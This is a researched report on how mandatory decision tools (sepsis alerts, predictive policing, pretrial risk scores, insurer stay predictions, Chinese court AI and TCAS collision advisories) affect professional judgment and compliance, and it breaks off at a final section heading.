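# Required AI Decision Tools and Professional Judgment in Medicine, Policing, Aviation and the Courts

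## The professions, the tools and how their performance is measured

Doctors, nurses, police officers, pilots and judges increasingly work with decision tools, software that gives them a prediction, an alert, a recommendation or a draft decision on a case. The term here includes flight automation that also acts on the aircraft. Professionals can choose whether to consult some of these tools. Use is required when a rule, an employer or the workflow removes that choice. Many safeguards for these tools depend on a person who checks the output and can reject it. Medicine, policing, aviation and the courts all now face the question of whether that person checks as carefully and objects as readily once the tool is compulsory.

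In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes a dispute over a sepsis alert. He was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that calls for early treatment. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman's vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that a rush of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that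 raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This account comes from Hart, and nobody can know what effect the fluids would have had. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said the hospital uses AI to support its staff's judgment, not replace it. That may well be the policy. The software only displayed a flag. The pressure on Hart came from a protocol that tied the flag to a treatment, and from a colleague who applied the protocol.

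Staff can feel required to follow a tool's recommendation even when management says it is optional. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that she doubted. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that she understood that an override, a decision that departs from the tool's advice, would need a physician's approval, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. UC Davis replied that it recommends the blood draw but does not require it, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care.

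### What the tools do

The simplest tool in medicine is a rule that triggers an alert. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) describes one for ward nurses, which alerts them when a patient's record contains at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and at least one sign of a failing organ. The nurse then notifies the physician or other clinician in charge and records having done so. Other alerts come from statistical models that developers fit to past patient records. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, makes one for sepsis that hospitals across the United States adopted. Image-detection software marks spots on a mammogram, a scan or live colonoscopy video that resemble a tumor or polyp, and the doctor decides whether the mark is significant.

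Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose, can suggest a diagnosis, give reasons for a treatment or summarize a long file. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, Scientific American reports. Some systems also take actions. A pilot project in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, despite objections from physician associations that want a human to keep oversight.

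Predictive policing tools forecast risk for either places or people. The place-based kind dates from around 2009. The law professor Andrew Ferguson explained in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that one early tool was inspired by seismology, on the theory that a burglary makes others nearby more likely, much as an earthquake leads to aftershocks. It used the type, time and place of reported incidents to map 500-by-500-foot areas where a given crime looked more likely. Officers received the maps with advice to patrol or park in those areas, and the software could report how long they stayed. Another method, described in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, forecasts risk from features of the surroundings such as bus stops and liquor stores.

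Person-based prediction is rarer. Operation LASER, a program of the Los Angeles Police Department, gave a person five points each for a violent crime on record, documented gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. The list was too long to be useful, so the department added a point for every police contact. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork in the department, noted in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that each stop therefore raised a person's score, which made another stop more likely. The department instructed officers to seek out the people with the highest scores but gave them wide discretion over what to do on meeting them.

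When a victim first reports violence by a partner in Spain, a police officer completes a form with 39 weighted indicators, and a system called VioGén converts them into a risk level from low to extreme. The officer can then use their own judgment to raise the level, according to the University of Oxford's *Spain* (2025), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice.

Pilots have worked with automation for far longer. On an airliner, the autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets engine power and the flight management system holds the route. The flight director only advises, showing on the pilot's main attitude display where to put the aircraft's nose and wings to follow the chosen path. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes all of these as tools. Pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times, and each must remain fully capable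 of flying by hand.

The collision warning system TCAS II leaves pilots less room for judgment. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft. They should look for it but not leave their assigned course based on the advisory alone. A resolution advisory displays a vertical maneuver, such as a climb, which the pilot should fly immediately. The FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013) allows exceptions if the maneuver would endanger the flight or the crew definitely has the other aircraft in sight. A crew that does not respond becomes responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. A pilot should never maneuver in the opposite direction, because the other aircraft may be following a coordinated instruction.

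American courts use risk scores, among other things, to decide whom to release before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a weighted checklist of nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. APPR explains in *How the PSA Works* that each factor carries points, and the totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of missing a hearing and one for the likelihood of a new arrest. A separate flag marks a raised likelihood of arrest for violence. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge makes the final decision.

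Similar-case retrieval gives judges earlier judgments rather than a score. Since July 2020, China's Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases in certain circumstances, such as when the governing principle is unclear. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), a case is similar if its basic facts, points of dispute or legal issues resemble those of the case at hand. Most of the results are not binding. A court should refer to a matching Guiding Case, which the Supreme People's Court has issued, and may consider the other results.

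*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes a prosecutor who enters the details of a theft into Shanghai's "206" system and gets back similar cases and a likely sentence. The software derives the sentence from over 50 variables, including whether the victim has forgiven the accused. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen's courts have built a language-model system covering 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation. Liu and Li (2025) observed in *How do judges use large language models?* that in a Shenzhen court the judge makes an initial decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Much of the other work done with AI is clerical. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) lists file review, transcripts, case retrieval and drafting among the main uses of AI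 in Chinese courts.

### From checklists to language models

There is often no reason to expect a finding about one of these tools to hold for the others. Anyone with the scoring table can recompute a PSA score by hand, and the same facts always give the same number. A model with dozens of variables may be just as consistent, but its user sees only the result, not how it was calculated. A checklist can be opaque too. Spain, for example, does not publish VioGén's weights. A language model accepts any question, may answer it differently when the wording changes, and gives reasons that read well whether or not they are sound. Evidence that judges disregard a bare number is therefore weak evidence about how they would treat a well-written argument.

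The pattern of errors also differs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged", because leading systems succeed at some very hard tasks and fail at some that look easy. A doctor who learns that a checklist overrates risk in elderly patients can correct for it, but jagged errors don't follow a simple pattern that a user could learn and correct for in the same way. Many of the tools in the published research are also weaker than those of late 2026. Deferring to a better tool does less harm on average, but the person checking it has fewer mistakes to learn from.

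Settings matter too. A pilot has seconds to answer a resolution advisory, and a judge may have days with a file.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

Any tool's performance can be measured by counting four outcomes. For a tool that detects sepsis, a hit is a patient with sepsis whom the tool flags, and a miss is one it doesn't flag. A false alarm is a patient without sepsis whom the tool flags, and a correct all-clear is one it doesn't flag. The same counts apply to a professional working without a tool. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of real cases that are flagged, and specificity is the share of non-cases that are not flagged. The base rate is the share of everyone assessed who has the condition.

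A single accuracy figure combines these and can hide the misses. According to the University of Oxford survey, EPV-R, a 20-item police scale for severe partner violence in the Basque Country, was right 73% of the time in its original validation on 450 police files. Its specificity was 81%, but it identified only 48% of the high-risk cases. Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence shows how hard it is to predict rare events. The list had 426 names, and only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on it, according to figures that John Hollywood of the research organization RAND presented in the National Academies volume.

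False alarms take up staff time, and requiring staff to use a tool can make that loss unavoidable. Speaking to Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every one.

Counting errors also depends on learning afterward whether a prediction was right, which is harder in some professions than in others. A defendant in jail cannot show that he would have come to court, so if a tool wrongly predicted that he would not, the error goes undetected. If a patrol car deters a burglary that the software correctly forecast, the forecast appears to have been wrong.

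### One thousand patients, three comparisons

In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, a base rate of 5%. The figures below compare a doctor working alone, the tool alone (counting every flag as a decision) and the doctor using the tool.

| | Doctor alone | Tool alone | Doctor with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Misses | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 95 | 190 | 120 |
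| Correct all-clears | 855 | 760 | 830 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35 of 130 (27%) | 40 of 230 (17%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |

A tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 950 of the 1,000 patients, more than in any column of the table, but it would find no sepsis. The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be right. If only 5 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, a tool with the same hit rate and specificity would produce 4 hits and 199 false alarms, so about one flag in fifty would be right. The physician Albert Wu of Johns Hopkins remarked in the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that most earlier systems of this type were wrong far more often than right. When a condition is rare, that can be true even of a tool that detects most of the patients who have it.

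The third column can't be calculated from the other two. Suppose the doctor and the tool would each have caught the same 31 patients, the doctor alone another 4, the tool alone another 9, and neither of them the last 6. If the doctor acted on every suspicion from either source, the pair would find 44 patients, but with many more false alarms. In the table, the doctor accepts 7 of the 9 cases that only the tool caught, but drops 2 of the 4 that only the doctor would have caught, because no flag appeared. That gives 31 + 7 + 2 = 40. The pair finds five more patients than the doctor would alone, but the total doesn't show that this comes from gaining seven and losing two. A rule that made overrides difficult could change the total, even with the same doctor and software.

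A doctor's score with the tool (third column) also doesn't show how well that doctor would do without it (first column). Another doctor might score 40 with the tool by accepting every flag, but find only 20 patients without it. The two doctors would have the same number of hits until the system went down. The first doctor's unaided score of 35 can change too, over years of working with a tool. The only way to measure unaided performance is to test the person without the tool on comparable cases.

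### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry behind that test predates modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about operators in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

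Operators struggle both to take over from the computer and to monitor it. Manual skills and knowledge fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may return to the controls as a novice, just when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Monitoring is hard because people cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An employer may insist on a written log to keep the operator alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, even a diligent operator has no clear basis for judging its decisions.

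Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and wrote mostly about machines that act rather than advise. She did extend the argument to advice, writing that an operator who follows a computer's instructions gets no practice in thinking and reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions himself. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills their monitors had gained by running them by hand, experience the next generation would not have. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable in the fields it examined, but the ironies remained.

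## What it means for a tool to be required

The nurse and the hospital at UC Davis disagreed about whether a sepsis alert obliged her to draw blood. Both may have been right, because people call a tool required when a written rule mandates its use and also when they expect to get in trouble for ignoring it. Written rules also differ in how much they require. A hospital can put an alert system on every ward without obliging anyone to read the alerts, and a rule that nurses must read the alerts may still leave them free to do nothing in response.

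### Five degrees of requirement

The degrees below run from the weakest demand on the professional to the strongest, each with a real rule.

1. *The tool must be installed.* An institution has to provide it, but the professional can leave it alone. The Supreme People's Court's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gave Chinese courts until 2025 to build a working system of AI applications.
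2. *The professional must look at the output.* Wininger (2024), in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, translated parts of a rule under which courts must search a database of selected past cases whenever they hear a case.
3. *The professional must respond.* Northern Light Health's sepsis alert is an example, since the nurse has to pass it on but doesn't have to agree with it.
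4. *The professional must justify a departure.* Caseworkers at the UK Home Office have to enter an explanation when they reject a recommendation from IPIC, a tool that picks out immigration cases for enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). A 2011 Kentucky law likewise asked judges for a reason when they departed from the release decision that a risk score pointed to.
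5. *The professional must obey.* The resolution advisory of an airliner's collision warning system comes closest, because it allows the pilot so few exceptions.

The scale measures how much choice a rule leaves professionals in a single case, not how good the tool is. They can override the tool at every degree short of obedience, but doing so takes more effort as the demands increase. A study of a "mandatory" tool could concern any of the five degrees, and a finding about doctors who had to look at a score may not hold for doctors who had to justify ignoring it.

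### Required automation on the flight deck

This scale suits tools that advise. An autopilot flies the aircraft, so the usual question is whether the pilot has to switch it on. *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes the use of automation or guidance systems as "often mandatory". One example is airspace with reduced vertical separation, where airliners at cruising height fly 1,000 feet apart instead of 2,000. Another is the RNP AR approach, a narrow and often curved path to the runway that an airline needs special authorization to fly. In both cases the pilot has to use the equipment but must still take over if something goes wrong.

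IATA also estimates that pilots typically have automation engaged for about 90–95% of the time. On a two-hour flight, that leaves 6 to 12 minutes of flying by hand, mostly around takeoff and landing. The figure combines airspace where rules demand automation with parts of the climb and descent where the airline or the pilot can choose, so it doesn't measure how much automation is required. IATA reports that some airlines encourage full automation at all times, while others promote manual flying when the workload is low or the airspace is simple. Two pilots could both use automation for 95% of a flight, one because the airline expects it and the other by preference.

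### Formal and practical requirements

A formal requirement is one set by someone with authority, whether in a statute, a hospital protocol or software that won't open the next screen until the user answers. A practical requirement exists when people face consequences for not using the tool or not following it, whatever the written rule.

An employer can in effect require a tool by tracking how often staff decisions match its output and holding staff to a target. Staff can still disagree with the tool in any single case, but those who do so often will miss the target. Payment rules can affect people outside the organization. If an insurer stops paying for a patient's care around the date its software predicted, the treating doctor may still recommend more, but the patient then has to pay for it. Fear of liability affects the doctor more directly, since an ignored warning stays in the record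 and may look damning after a bad outcome.

Paperwork is the least visible of these pressures. Suppose a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day, and rejecting one takes two minutes longer than accepting it. Rejecting a quarter of them would add half an hour to the day. A caseworker with a backlog therefore has a reason to disagree less often, even though disagreement is allowed.

Written policy may not show any of this. The evidence, which employers often dispute, has to come from internal documents, the software's design and what staff say about their work.

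### IPIC and the cost of saying no

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, first piloted IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) in 2016. The tool applies fixed rules to immigration records and does not use machine learning. Each rule selects people for a possible next step, such as preparing their removal from the country, and the results go to caseworkers. The caseworkers are civil servants rather than police officers, though their work is a form of law enforcement.

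Rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one, at least according to Home Office training materials that Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained through freedom of information requests. Caseworkers have to accept or reject every recommendation, though some versions also let them put one on hold. They must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and after a rejection they must also make sure that the case doesn't come back with the same recommendation. *Automating the hostile environment*, the group's earlier analysis, adds that staff have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaigners call such features "design nudges" and worry that busy officials will rubber-stamp the output.

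The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action isn't appropriate (*Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework system. Privacy International, by contrast, describes acceptance as leading to action. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents. The campaigners' complaint of August 2025 raised the separate question of whether the department's use of the tool was lawful.

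The absence of targets removes the most direct form of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work. That work may be justified, since a note on why a recommendation was wrong could help the Home Office correct the rule behind it. Neither side gives the rejection rate, which we would need, preferably from before and after the explanation became compulsory, to tell whether the form changes decisions. The choice to accept or reject also covers only the people the rules select, so a caseworker can't use it to correct the tool for leaving someone out.

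### nH Predict and the length-of-stay target

Many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits through a private insurer, under a plan called Medicare Advantage. When one of these patients leaves the hospital for a nursing home, the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

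The health news outlet STAT obtained internal naviHealth documents, which a news report in the AI Incident Database describes. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One case manager, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

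These margins are very small. For one patient, whose case the STAT reporters Ross and Herman investigated, the predicted stay was 16.6 days, so a 3% margin was about 12 hours and a 1% margin about four. Since nursing homes count stays in days, the target probably applied to an average over many patients. A case manager could then have kept one patient longer if other stays were shorter, which would leave some discretion over individual patients but almost none over the caseload as a whole.

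UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over denied claims, calls nH Predict a "care support tool". The company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, may approve care but may not deny it. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's information and decides. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson said that the predictions "are estimates only".

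Even if all of this is correct, the target could have shaped decisions. A coordinator who cannot deny care can still decide when to send a case to someone who can, and a target tied to the prediction would give them a reason to do so around the predicted date. Ross and Herman also found that a physician, a naviHealth medical director, cited the predicted 16.6 days when asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria.

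The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The judge left for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and did not rule on whether the 1% target existed. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the insurer brought in naviHealth's review staff and the software together, so the increase can't be credited to the tool alone. On September 1, 2026, the court was still setting deadlines for expert evidence (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

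### What Chinese judges have to do

In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that AI now had a role in every verdict in China (Chen, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*). The report's strongest claim was that judges must consult AI on every case and explain any rejection of its advice. If true, judges across the whole country would have a duty to justify departing from the AI's advice.

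The newspaper was reporting on an engineering article whose lead author directed the Supreme People's Court's information center. *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes software that every judge can reach from the desktop. The software recommends legal provisions and similar cases, helps draft documents and corrects errors in them. The article is good evidence that courts had installed these tools, but it sets out no duty to consult them or to explain a disagreement with them. It also describes the main difficulty of such projects as "making use of it" rather than building it, which suggests that judges did not all have to use the system on every case.

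Five months after the newspaper report, the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions. Article 5 gives all users the right to decide whether to use judicial AI and to stop using it. The output is for reference only, and whoever makes the decision is accountable for it. These provisions are hard to reconcile with a duty to consult AI on every case. The Opinions are the most authoritative statement of national policy among these sources, though practice in a particular court may differ. Another article encourages courts to develop software that warns of deviations from the usual standards of judgment, as an aid to court management. If a supervisor runs that check on a judge's draft, the supervisor is arguably the user, so the judge's right to decline may not prevent the check.

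The duty to search for similar cases has a separate history. *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) described a compulsory search before judgment, which the Supreme People's Court was considering because of its confidence in AI and big data. The 2020 guidance was narrower. According to the Library of Congress, it required a search in cases where the governing principle was unclear, cases proposed for discussion by a court's adjudication committee, and cases where a court president or division head ordered one. When a party relied on a Guiding Case, the court had to state in its judgment whether it had referred to that case, and why.

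The May 2024 rule requires courts to search the new case database in every case. In Wininger's translation, courts decide "with reference to" similar cases in the database and may borrow their reasoning, but may not use them as the legal basis of a judgment. When a party cites a case from the database, the court must respond in its judgment. *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (Finder, 2024) explains that judges also have a personal reason to comply, because their use of these cases counts in their performance evaluations.

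This requirement comes closest to a national duty to use a tool on every case, but the tool is a searchable collection of cases that people have chosen and edited. In December 2024 it held 4,338 cases, and Finder got three results when she searched for "sexual harassment". All the experienced judges in her small, informal sample said they would consult the database because they had to and because it helped with similar cases, though several said it had too few cases for comparison. China Daily reports that in 2025 a lawyer in the national legislature was still proposing upgrades such as AI-powered filtering and personalized recommendations.

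Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a short account from March 2026 based on fieldwork and documents, describes stricter requirements. Judges must run searches in which an algorithm selects similar cases, and the software raises an alert when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. The judge must then justify the deviation to the court's leadership before going ahead. In one court in Jiangsu province, judges described an AI drafting platform as "multiple-choice justice". Luo doesn't identify a specific rule behind the alerts or say how many courts use them, so this is evidence of practice in some courts only. Variation between courts would not be surprising, because Xu and colleagues describe tens of thousands of separate systems, which courts at different levels largely build and run for themselves.

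Therefore, neither the rules nor the article behind the newspaper report supports the claim that every Chinese judge must consult AI on every case. There is good evidence that judges have the tools on their desktops and must search the case database. Some also have to defend a deviation to their superiors, so their right to decline AI may matter little.

### Hard cases

A doctor who can dismiss a pop-up alert with one click is free to treat the patient as before, but the doctor still has to close the alert, so the hospital has required a response. Software can record the click but not whether the doctor read the alert, the same weakness that Bainbridge saw in operators' written logs. A default is a stronger requirement, because an order filled in by the software takes effect unless the doctor changes it, so doing nothing counts as agreement. Use is optional only if the doctor can switch the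 feature off without a penalty, and even then most doctors may leave it on.

Some optional tools are risky to leave unused. Image-detection software, for example, might be optional for radiologists even though most of them use it. If a radiologist leaves it off and misses a tumor it would have marked, a supervisor or a lawyer may ask why. Whether the tool is required in practice therefore depends on what radiologists think will happen to them if they don't use it. They may be mistaken, as the hospital said the nurse at UC Davis was, but a mistaken fear can change behavior as much as a justified one. To classify such a tool, a researcher has to ask its users as well as read the policy.

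A tool can also constrain professionals who never use it. The physician treating a nursing-home patient doesn't have to open nH Predict, but if the insurer ends payment near the predicted date, the patient may go home then, against the physician's advice. This isn't required use by the physician, because the physician has no recommendation to accept or reject and can only dispute the insurer's decision after it arrives.

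## What a requirement does to behavior

In many studies of decision tools, professionals choose when to use the tool, and the cases they choose are not typical. One doctor may open a diagnostic tool only when a patient puzzles her, while a colleague who likes the software opens it for everyone. Cases with and without the tool then also differ in their patients and doctors. Because of this selection problem, results from optional use do not show the effect of a requirement, which would also cover the cases and professionals that optional use missed.

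Sales staff at a large online education company in China could either pick a teacher for a child's trial lesson themselves or let an algorithm do it. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Xinyu Cao, Chenshan Hu and colleagues, reports that staff underused the algorithm and often saved it for weak leads, the families least likely to buy a course. In an invented example, 30% of good leads and 10% of weak ones buy, whoever picks the teacher. If staff use the algorithm for 20 good leads and 80 weak ones, 6 + 8 = 14 families buy. If they pick the teacher themselves for 80 good leads and 20 weak ones, 24 + 2 = 26 buy. The algorithm seems about half as effective as staff, although the difference comes entirely from which leads it was used for.

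The distortion can also make a tool look better than it is, for example if the most careful doctors open it most often. Giving the tool to a random half of the doctors doesn't fully solve the problem either. If those doctors still decide when to consult it, the trial measures the effect of offering the tool, which may be very different from the effect of requiring it. A developer can change the measured effect without changing the tool's advice, as when AI Consult, a language-model tool for clinicians in Nairobi, switched from running on request to running all the time.

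Requiring a tool differs most from offering it when few people choose to use it. A University of Hong Kong (2026) teaching case describes a medical device firm where most employees were inactive in the usage logs until management intervened, even though the tool cut some market research from days to minutes. Results from the few volunteers at such a firm would be a poor guide to everyone else. To measure the effect of a requirement, someone has to impose one and compare what happens with what would have happened without it.

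### Kentucky's compulsory risk scores

Kentucky judges had access to pretrial risk scores from 1976 but did not use them consistently. In February 2011 the legislature passed House Bill 463, which took effect that June and required judges to consider the score in bail decisions. The bill also made immediate release without money bail the default for defendants whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. A judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason.

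Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare judges' decisions before and after the Kentucky law. The law applied to the whole state at once, so there were no Kentucky courts without the requirement to compare against. A sudden change in June 2011 is hard to explain by anything but the law. Gradual changes over the following years are harder to attribute, partly because Kentucky replaced its own checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. Both tools were points systems, much simpler than the language models of 2026.

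Judges changed the terms of release much more than the number of people released. In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reported from Stevenson's study. But among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the people the default was meant for, the share who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, according to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). This is probably because many of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Keeping that money still matters to their families, but the legislature had wanted to reduce the number of people in jail.

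If judges had always followed the default of release without money bail, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points, to 100%. The median judge followed it for only 37% of these defendants. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others almost never did, although all of them worked under the same statute and saw scores from the same tool.

Even the early change, which would have looked like a modest success in a study ending in 2011, faded. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without bail had disappeared. The overall release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants fell back faster, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

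Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. Some increase is expected when more people are free, since a defendant in jail can't miss a hearing or be arrested for a new offense outside. Defendants with no money at stake may also have had less reason to return to court. Supporters of risk scores had hoped that better selection would let courts release more people without harming public safety, but that did not happen in Kentucky. This doesn't mean the scores were inaccurate, because judges overruled the default so often that the state never tried releasing everyone the tool rated low or moderate risk.

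House Bill 463 required judges to read the score and also made release the default, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of these two changes. The requirement might have changed little by itself, and the default might have had the same effect without any score, because judges who wanted to set bail now had to explain why. The economist Alex Albright has since used Kentucky data to try to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The safest conclusion is that the compulsory score, the default and the duty to give reasons together produced a small increase in release that did not last.

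In 2002, Virginia adopted a sentencing risk tool statewide to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders, whom judges could divert from prison or jail to a lighter sanction. Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this to the pressures on judges. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a harmless person is kept in jail. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints them. In New Jersey, where governors who supported bail reform appointed the judges, the jail population fell steeply after the state adopted risk assessment. But New Jersey introduced its tool as part of a comprehensive bail reform, so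 the comparison can't show whether the method of appointment mattered. The explanation is plausible, but Stevenson and Doleac did not test it in Kentucky or Virginia. If it is right, judges who receive a score have more information but the same reasons to be cautious.

### Orders that pilots must obey

Judges in Kentucky were free to disagree, but pilots have almost no such freedom when the collision warning system TCAS issues a resolution advisory. The instructions in the European Air Traffic Management Programme's *Inappropriate Response to RAs Seriously Degrades ACAS Safety Benefits* (2002) also barred controllers from trying to modify the flight path of an aircraft that was responding to an advisory.

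Many pilots do not follow resolution advisories as required. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) analyzed a year of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Advisories were rare, about one for every 6,567 flight hours. The paper measured the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds into the first advisory of each encounter, excluding advisories that ended sooner. Pilots had followed 38% of the advisories. The response was too weak in 24% of cases and excessive in 4%, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction from what the advisory ordered.

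These figures need care, because eight seconds can be too short. The revised edition of the full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), gives the example of an aircraft in level flight ordered to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The standard model gives the pilot five seconds to react, and the aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate at the standard acceleration of 0.25 g. A textbook response therefore takes 8.1 seconds, and the first scoring method counts it as too weak. A pilot who was climbing when the order came needs even longer.

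The radar data also introduces errors. An advisory could appear in the data up to three or four seconds after the pilot saw it, so some pilots had more time to respond than the scoring assumed. The software that tracks aircraft for controllers smooths the aircraft's movements, so its estimate of vertical speed can be wrong when that speed is changing quickly. Flight recorders would settle most of these doubts. Airlines use them to check their own crews but usually don't share the results.

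Of the advisories that lasted at least twelve seconds, pilots were following 55% at the twelve-second mark. The share moving the wrong way had fallen to 18%, while 16% of responses were still too weak and 11% were now excessive. Some of the apparent disobedience at eight seconds was probably delay, but delay doesn't explain all of it. In an account of the radar study, FlightGlobal reported that compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the orders lasted, and that about half of the responses to them fell short of the required rate, even with a generous margin. A prompt response is especially important when the system strengthens or reverses its first order, but pilots responded to these changes too weakly or in the wrong direction about half the time.

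About two-thirds of all advisories told the pilot to level off. TCAS often issues this order when an aircraft climbs quickly toward its assigned altitude with another aircraft 1,000 feet above. TCAS predicts a conflict from their closing speed, even if the controller has separated them correctly. A pilot who already plans to level off may see the order as a nuisance. That might explain some of the weak responses, but the study did not examine pilots' reasons.

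Conflicting instructions may also lead people to depart from a tool they are required to follow. The aviation journalist Learmount described an encounter in which a controller told the crew of a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before TCAS ordered them to descend. The crew were required to obey TCAS, and departed from its order only because they were following the controller's. The 767 and an Airbus A319 passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometer apart horizontally.

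The radar study can't show the requirement's effect, because the advisories weren't optional for any of the pilots. Compliance might be far lower without the rule. The study does show that compliance can fall far short of what a rule requires, even in a profession that trains people to follow it. Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, so better compliance should make flying safer, although some of their samples were small.

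IFALPA and IFATCA, the international associations of pilots and air traffic controllers, wrote in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that the trend "remains alarming" and called for recurrent training. Airbus offers two engineering functions that address the problem. One reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace, which should mean fewer nuisance orders. The other links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director. If the autopilot is on, it flies the maneuver, and if it is off, the flight director shows the pilot what to fly. The rule is the same as on aircraft without the link, but with the autopilot on, a pilot who does nothing now complies. Compliance then no longer depends on a startled person reacting within a few seconds.

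### An alert that blocks the prescription

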